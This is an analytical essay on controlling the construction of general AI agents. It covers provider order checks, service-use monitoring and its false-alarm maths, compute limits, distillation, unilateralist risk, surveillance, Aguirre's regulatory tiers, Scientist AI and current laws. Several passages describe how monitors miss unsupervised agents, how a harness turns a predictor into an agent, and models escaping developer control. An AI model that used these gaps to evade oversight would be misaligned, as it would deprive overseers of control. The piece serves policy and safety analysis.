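| How long it runs | Until the last page | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| What it remembers | A list of terms | Schools and their complaints | Anything useful |
| What it may spend | Nothing | €50 per refund | The whole budget |
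| Goal | Translate this book | Settle each complaint | Make as much profit as possible |

The complaints agent differs from the business agent mainly in its memory, its budget and its goal. These are settings or instructions, which someone can change without rebuilding the agent. A provider that looks only at the code and training will therefore either allow both agents or refuse both.

Drexler thought there was no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. McCluskey was more hopeful and expected that machine-learning developers could explain the difference between narrow and broad goals to one another, at least well enough to agree on the cases that matter. But McCluskey found the distinction hard to apply once a program needs to remember things between jobs, as nearly all useful agents do.

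The provider could look at the request instead. It could reasonably require customers to specify Drexler's four bounds: the system's purpose, what it may do, what resources it may use, and which side effects are acceptable. The publisher's profit order would specify only the purpose, so the service would ask for a budget and a list of forbidden methods. Because the publisher is greedy and careless rather than malicious, it might supply them. That would take a few minutes and make the system meaningfully safer. Somebody who wanted a dangerous agent could lie, and the provider would need another way to find out.

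### What components and how much computing power

A provider and customer who agree on an order could still limit the information the system receives. Drexler points out that a system cannot perform a task that depends on information it doesn't have, however opaque its workings are. The same is true of systems that work together, because none of them can pass on information it lacks. Developers can also keep a system's memory separate from its ability to do a job, so that it starts each job with no memory of earlier ones.

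Drexler also claimed that abilities far from a system's task "will be reliably absent". A translation system, for instance, could not drive a car. General models have made this claim outdated. A developer who builds the publisher's translator from one starts with a system that can also write programs and plan a sales campaign, and may or may not shrink it afterward. The provider can still withhold things outside the model, such as the customer's bank account, the records of other businesses or the right to order new tools. This would not affect the publisher, because its complaints agent needs none of them.

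A limit on computing power is easier to apply, since the provider has to measure it anyway for billing. Suppose the provider allows each order 1,000 hours on one advanced chip, at $3 an hour. The publisher could spend up to $3,000 on training its translator. A new general model costing $100 million would take about 33 million hours, or about 33,000 times the limit. But the AI systems that post-trained small models in Rank and colleagues' experiment had only ten hours on one chip, and a harness needs no training. The limit would therefore stop customers from building a better general model than those on sale, but would place almost no restriction on agents built from existing models. It would also require a company that wanted to train a large model of the weather or of proteins to apply for an exemption.

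### Watching which services a task uses

Drexler's more original suggestion, in section 9.7 of his report, is to monitor which services a system uses. Every large task consists of smaller ones, and a system that uses separate services for them leaves a record of what it needed. Someone can read this record without understanding how any of the services works. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but if it began to use services for making neurotoxins that could be delivered in food, the pattern might trigger a warning. He calls this a kind of "mind reading", and adds that a provider could also restrict the range of services open to a system.

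The method should be good at catching a task that doesn't belong. For example, a reviewer would question why the publisher's translator requested a competitor's sales figures. The method is much less able to detect a lack of supervision. An agent running the publishing house unsupervised would use the same forecasting, pricing, contract and advertising services as a careful owner who approved every decision, because the business needs them either way.

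Monitoring requests also works only if the system has to get what it needs from outside services. Drexler expected this to happen naturally, since a system trained with access to a good outside tool does not need to develop the same ability internally. With a general model, a lot of the planning, forecasting and writing takes place inside one network and leaves no record of requests. The provider can still see the agent's actions, such as payments and emails, if they pass through the provider's computers.

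False alarms would be common even with a good detector, because dangerous orders are rare. If a fraction *b* of orders is dangerous, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of the dangerous orders and a fraction *a* of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged orders that are really dangerous is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

Suppose that one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million orders, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged order in 1,100 would be dangerous. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three employees' working time for a year, which a large provider could easily afford. The burden would fall more on customers, who would have to wait and explain themselves for about 10,000 harmless orders.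 One dangerous order would still get through, and by Dai's reasoning one could be enough.

In section 9.8, Drexler leaves AI developers to decide which measures to use as they learn which kinds of system fail. He does not claim that any particular measure is necessary or sufficient.

### Reserving strategic planners for a few people

In McCluskey's reading of section 27.7, senior decision makers keep powerful planning services to themselves. Drexler did not propose this stricter control, but as a policy it would withhold the component that Dai's quickly built agent depends on.

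The policy would deny small firms, charities and local governments advice that their largest competitors and their own national governments could get. A critic of Drexler's talk feared that if only a few people had full access to such services, the rest would have no hope of removing them from power. That danger would exist even if nobody built an agent. The restriction could also delay the defences, because far more people than a few leaders would have to plan and install them.

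Planning is also hard to separate from a model's other abilities. Planning a takeover would use at least some of the same abilities as arranging a school timetable or a book launch. In practice, a provider would have to withhold its strongest model as a whole, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and customers who wanted it for chemistry or translation would lose access too.

### What the finished system may do

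A provider has the most control over an agent that runs on the provider's own computers. Every step the agent takes requires a call to the model, and the provider can refuse the call. The provider could also set a spending limit, require a person's approval for certain actions, forbid the agent to order or train other AI systems, or stop the agent after 90 days unless the customer renews it.

Of these restrictions, an expiry date burdens honest customers least. The publisher would have to confirm about four times a year that it still wanted its complaints agent. An agent whose owner had died, gone bankrupt or lost interest would stop within three months, though the business agent could still do harm between renewals. A ban on training other systems would also be no burden to most customers, and would keep an agent from using the provider's services to make its own replacement. Approvals are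 more burdensome because, as Gwern argued, people have to be available and paying attention.

Anthropic already prefers to keep customized models on computers where it can supervise them. Its ban on training exempts customers who use its own fine-tuning services, provided the training is only for use within those services. A customer can therefore have a model suited to its work without receiving a copy of it.

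However, providers leave most of the supervision of agents' everyday conduct to customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of Dots responsible for what the agents do, for setting appropriate limits and for "reviewing actions and communications". This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong printer, but it offers little protection against a customer who doesn't want to supervise the agents.

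### What the developers' own thresholds trigger

Many developers have also promised to take precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. As a model approaches one of these levels, they usually protect its parameters better against theft and put stronger safeguards on its use.

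A threshold for AI research is therefore mainly a rule about how a company handles its own model, and it affects the publisher's order only indirectly. Better security helps preserve the other controls, because a provider cannot refuse anything to someone who has stolen the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, described the available safeguards on use as still at an early stage. These include user monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

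On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company can meet this threshold by observing the acceleration or only expecting it. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Deciding early helps because precautions take time to put in place. But Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with AI development five months before, so a provider can evidently limit such help without waiting for a threshold, and reaching one need not change what an ordinary customer can order.

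### Distillation as a test of enforcement

The ban on training competing models is the best available test of whether providers can enforce a rule against customers who badly want to break it. Customers can break it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone who can query the stronger model can collect its answers, so the provider has to work out what a customer intends to do with them.

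In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens of text in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The abilities allegedly copied included "agentic functions", which an agent's builder would want most. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which had then been public for only about three months.

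Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The advisory is better evidence that large-scale copying took place than of exactly who copied what and when.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American firms also use, some of them on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry objected to treating distillation as an offence but did not deny that Chinese companies distil American models.

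Documents from China confirm that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published in November, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. One group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In another project, the university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such teams, the coordinating role that worried Ngo. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using outputs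 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents show that companies distilled models but not how good the resulting models would have been without distillation. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

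The providers' rules did not prevent the copying, although they may have made it slower and more expensive. An order for an agent is easier to police in some respects, because the publisher is not a large company in a country whose government defends the practice, and it would probably give up if its supplier refused. But the order is harder to detect. The distillers sent millions of requests and still got what they wanted, while building a harness takes perhaps one afternoon's conversation, which looks like any other programming job. A provider would have a better chance of noticing the agent once it was running and calling the model thousands of times a day.

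Stricter enforcement could harm legitimate customers. The agencies advise providers to improve detection, share more information with other companies, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. Anthropic had dropped a similar kind of hidden interference with AI developers in June. The publisher has good reason to send thousands of similar translation requests, and if a detector wrongly flagged them, it could print worse chemistry books without knowing why.

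### Models that others run, and agents that providers build

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. Anyone who downloads the model can run it in any harness without opening an account or placing an order. Such models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a provider's refusal mostly delays a customer. Distillation may shorten the delay, because several of the companies in the US advisory release their models openly, and skills they copy from a restricted model can end up in one that anybody can download. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released openly.

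Customers can also try another supplier. Suppose that twelve providers each have a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, and that they decide independently. The chance that all twelve refuse is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%,

so a persistent customer would find a willing supplier almost half the time. If the providers shared information about refused orders, their decisions would no longer be independent and the odds would improve, but an innocent customer whom one company had misjudged might then find every other company closed as well.

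The provider may also build the agent. OpenAI and Meta already sell or give away their own agents, and a company that earns money from an agent has a reason to judge it safe. A provider's usage terms bind only its customers. Anthropic, for example, limited how much Fable 5 helps outsiders develop advanced models, while giving AI a growing share of the same work inside the company.

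## What law and international agreement would have to do

A provider's refusal affects only its own customers. A law can bind every builder in a country, and a treaty can extend the same rule to other countries. Either would have to work almost everywhere, because one builder is enough to end the preparation window.

### How complete restraint must be

Suppose that *n* companies, governments and skilled individuals are each able to build a dangerous agent, and that each does so in a given year with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds an agent that year is

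1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Each actor's yearly probability | 10 actors | 50 actors | 500 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep the combined yearly risk from 500 capable actors under 5%, a law would have to hold each actor's yearly risk to about one in 10,000. At 5% a year, the total risk over ten years would still be about 40%. If defences take three years to build and the total risk over those years must stay under 5%, the limit for each actor falls to about one in 29,000 a year.

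Reducing the number of capable actors from 500 to 50 helps about as much as making each of the 500 ten times more careful. Partial compliance helps much less than one might hope. If 450 of the 500 obey the law perfectly and the other 50 each still pose a 1% risk per year, the combined yearly risk is 39%.

Real actors do not decide independently, because a new open-weight model or a frightening accident affects all of them at once. Suppose *p*, each actor's chance of building an agent in a given year, is zero in nine years out of ten and 10% in the tenth, when a new model makes agents easy to build. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 500 actors builds an agent in a randomly chosen year is about 10%, compared with 99% if each actor had an independent 1% chance every year. Rivalry raises the chance, because a government that suspects another of building an agent becomes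 more likely to build one too.

Actors also differ in how careful they are. If 499 of them are extremely careful and one has a 50% chance of building an agent, the total risk is about 50%, and making the other 499 more careful would barely reduce it. Ngo doubted that the world could coordinate well enough to prevent agents from being built. Shah put the chance of having both powerful services and very good coordination at 5%, a figure he admitted he had made up.

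### Builders who mean well

Some of the people who go ahead may be trying to help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same formula for a group whose members all want what is best for the world. Each member estimates, with some random error, the value of a project such as releasing a new technology, and acts alone if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member's estimate therefore determines whether the project goes ahead.

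If a project's true value is *V* and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one member wrongly approves a harmful project with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that probability is 16%. Although nobody in the example is greedy or reckless, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 58% with five.

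Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They can discuss the matter first, defer to the group, or raise their own standard by asking what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the project. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the project seems better than average by at least one standard deviation.

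A ban on agents could fail because one optimistic builder breaks it or because one reluctant government blocks it. If a treaty needs 20 countries to ratify it, and each does so with 95% probability, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of coming into force.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that the principle's inventors concede this. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but a weaker reason not to apply it to a dangerous agent, because one bad decision could cause irreversible harm.

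### A vulnerable world and the surveillance it might need

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

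Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can make countries cooperate on the most serious matters, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

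Unified agents that are cheap to build would be a black ball of this kind if they were also powerful enough to devastate a civilization. Drexler's defences are meant to keep them from being that powerful. If the defences are not ready in time, the world has to rely on stopping people from building such agents.

Persuasion would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few of them it would take to cause it. The formula gives a similar result when there are many actors. With *p* at 1%, reducing the number of actors from 500 to 250 lowers the yearly risk only from 99% to 92%.

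Bostrom considers intensive surveillance for the worst cases. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom says that whether such a system works depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is, and whether officers can tell it from acts that should remain legal. All three make building a harness hard to police, since it can take an afternoon and looks like ordinary programming. An officer who watched someone connect a model to an email account would have to know what the agent was for, and perhaps how capable the model was. Watching large data centers would be easier and far less intrusive,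 but it would reveal little about small builders.

Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect a dictatorship from revolt or let an intolerant majority suppress people who live differently, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He gives no overall verdict. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics read Bostrom's claim too broadly, since he calls mass surveillance necessary only under certain assumptions about the technology.

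Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. Bombs and germs mostly harm people when somebody intends it, so the point about motives is more reassuring for them than for agents. The publisher could cause a disaster with an agent while wanting only to sell textbooks.

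Bostrom also suggests a milder measure for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would sell DNA synthesis as a service and nobody else would own the machines. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the strongest general models on providers' computers. This is feasible for unreleased models, but providers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

### Permitting tools and restricting general agents

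A more targeted law would not restrict bounded AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that most of the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to restrict those systems. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but does nothing else.

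His rules become stricter as a system gains more of these properties. Developers of the stronger systems would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
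| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the measure in the last row is an outright ban. A company could still build a general agent below the limit if it persuaded the authorities that people could control the agent.

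Aguirre's definition of autonomy is the part most useful to the dispute over development services. He counts a system as autonomous if someone can "easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision, so a regulator would judge a general model as though somebody had already written a harness for it. The publisher's translator might fall into the strictest permitted category if it were a leading model given translation instructions, but a smaller version that could only translate would not. This would give developers a reason to build narrow services. Aguirre cites Drexler's model as one way to build capable systems from parts that people understand, and argues that limits on computing power would make this approach more practical. He admits it may be hard to create a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

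#### Limits on computing power

Aguirre proposes a maximum of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. No model had used that much computation in training when he published the proposal in March 2025. The limit on running speed is meant to keep an AI system from thinking too fast for people to follow. It corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working on a single system, and the publisher's agent would run far below it.

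Enforcement would depend on controlling the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, so an agreement would need the cooperation of only a few firms. New chips could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometers away.

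Aguirre proposes that the US government first ask companies to pause any new training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, it would require companies operating in the country to register every run above 10²⁵ operations. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the best chips.

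These limits would weaken with time. Aguirre cites research finding that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in five years, which is also below the registration threshold. The agency could lower the limits, but each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

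#### Liability

Aguirre wants to change the law on damages sooner, because legislators could do that before a regulator exists. Someone harmed normally has to prove that a company was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, he would make developers and operators strictly liable, so no proof of fault would be needed. Liability would also be joint, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any company involved. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges.

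If the publisher's agent caused schools €50 million in losses and the publisher had only €5 million, the company that supplied the model might have to pay the other €45 million. That risk would give the company a strong reason to ask what the publisher wanted before taking the order. But liability would do little to discourage a small group with no money, or anyone who expects the agent to put them beyond the reach of courts. It also provides compensation only after the harm, and Aguirre agrees that it is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks.

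#### What the proposal could reach

Of the three grades of work described earlier, the limits on computing power would mainly restrict the development of new general models. They would also restrict some post-training, because Aguirre counts all the computing power behind a model, including what was used to train the original model or a stronger model whose answers it learned from. Hardly anything in the plan would stop someone from writing a harness for a permitted or already downloaded model. The approval rule is meant to address this gap by keeping dangerous models from becoming available, so its success depends on regulators recognizing them before release.

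### An AI that predicts and does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest building a general model, which they call Scientist AI, designed to understand the world without having goals for changing it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

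Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, including claims that are false or meant to deceive. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. If a company's website says its medicine is safe, the system would assess both whether the medicine is safe and whether the company had a reason to say so. It would keep several competing theories and give less weight to complicated ones. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start out 1,024 times less likely.

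The system would also start each question with no memory of earlier ones. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, so it would have no reason to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help with research and to check the actions of other AI systems.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later gave a partial mathematical argument for this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm while its safety check is in place. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would favor this rare pattern.

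The safety check compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system gives no answer and 1% when it does, the increase is

ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3.

The system withholds the answer if this number exceeds a limit that people have set. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a system that acts. A separate program receives the goal and proposes a step, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates what would happen. Depending on the estimate, the system takes the step, asks a person to approve it, or replaces it with something safer.

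The separation makes the design easier to inspect, but also easy to misuse. Bengio and colleagues say a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and including the result in the next question. This is almost exactly the loop Dai described in 2019. Bengio and colleagues say preventing such misuse will take technical safeguards, good security around the system, and laws. The mathematical argument explicitly excludes misuse of an honest predictor, and its guarantees do not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

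Scientist AI therefore gives developers something to build instead of a new general model, the most expensive grade of work. It would also make accidents less likely, because a careful user would have a model with no goals of its own. But someone who stole or downloaded the model could remove the safety check and write a harness as easily as for any other model.

Bengio and colleagues accept that treaties and regulations can make this less likely but cannot rule it out. They add that people may someday need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a dangerous one, and that Scientist AI could help find out whether a safe one is possible. A permanent ban on all general agents would prevent that defence.

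### What existing laws require

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California, New York or China forbids building a general agent. They mostly require developers to test powerful models, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents:

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
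| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, in force from January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
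| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies that offer such services to the public | Follow content and data rules, and for influential services pass a security assessment and register the algorithm |

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation, but it does not ban agents for being general and autonomous. The European Commission can consider autonomy, among other factors, when it decides whether a model below the threshold needs the stricter rules. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general model. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a power to stop an agent, and it applies to one model at a time, after officials have found a problem.

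The Act's rules for general models mostly don't apply to small builders. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten hours on one H100, the limit in Rank and colleagues' post-training experiment, provides at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 90,000 times less. Writing a harness involves no training. The Act also exempts military systems, and Aguirre criticizes it for not treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

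California's law comes close to describing a dangerous agent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control, or that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But large developers only have to explain how they assess and manage such risks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

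China may soon go further. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that cover a system's whole life, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. It is unclear from this promise whether the standards will limit what an agent may be built to do.

The publisher would therefore not break any of these laws just by ordering its business agent. If the agent chose among job applicants, the EU's rules on high-risk uses would require human oversight of that task. The ordinary law that already applies to publishers would cover its prices, contracts and advertising.

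### What governments have agreed

International agreements are even weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Among them were France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside tests "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States and China, the two countries whose cooperation matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

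After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (both are reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

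A channel for incidents could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but it would not reduce the number of people who can build an agent. Neither government has publicly agreed to limit training, inspect the other's data centers or forbid any kind of system.

Bostrom points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both recognized the nuclear threat for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. Governments need time to negotiate an agreement and then to set up inspections. If they wait until a dangerous agent is clearly possible, they may not have enough time for either.

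### The case against restriction

A law strict enough to hold hundreds of actors to one chance in 10,000 would give whoever enforced it enormous power. Under Aguirre's plan, a regulator could switch off the chips that a large part of the economy depends on. He concedes that this resembles nationalizing computing power, though he prefers it to governments taking over the strongest AI. A government could use the same controls against a newspaper or an opposition party. If approval were expensive, the largest AI companies could also obtain it more easily than their smaller competitors, and might welcome the rule for that reason.

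Restriction would also deprive people of things they want. Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can wait for safe general agents and still enjoy nearly all the benefits, whereas a disaster could be permanent. This is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but less so for somebody who will die of a disease during the wait. The loss from banning agents is small if Drexler is right that services can do the same work, but if Gwern is right that supervision becomes more expensive as AI gets faster, the loss grows every year, and so does the temptation to break the ban.

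The most serious practical weakness of a ban is that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but they cannot count copies of a downloaded model or find every harness. A ban could therefore stop careful companies while reckless ones continued in secret. This might even reduce safety, because Drexler's defences depend on responsible developers having AI at least as good as everyone else's. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to verify, since few organizations could hide such a run.

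Governments also have to choose what kind of industry to supervise. In section 34.5 of his report, Drexler observes that a centralized industry makes centralized control possible, while a divided one offers other safeguards, but he does not say which is better. If different organizations held complementary capabilities, they would depend on one another and could insist on seeing what the others were doing. For example, one company might train general models and another might own the computers that run agents, so neither could release a powerful agent without the other's consent.

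Central control and mutual dependence have both become harder to maintain. Central control depends on the leading models staying on a few companies' computers, but open-weight models are only months behind. Mutual dependence requires that no organization can do everything itself, but the largest developers already train general models, build the harnesses and run the finished agents. To divide the work again, governments would have to break up those companies or forbid them to combine these activities. They have done this in other industries, such as banking and telephones, though it usually took years.
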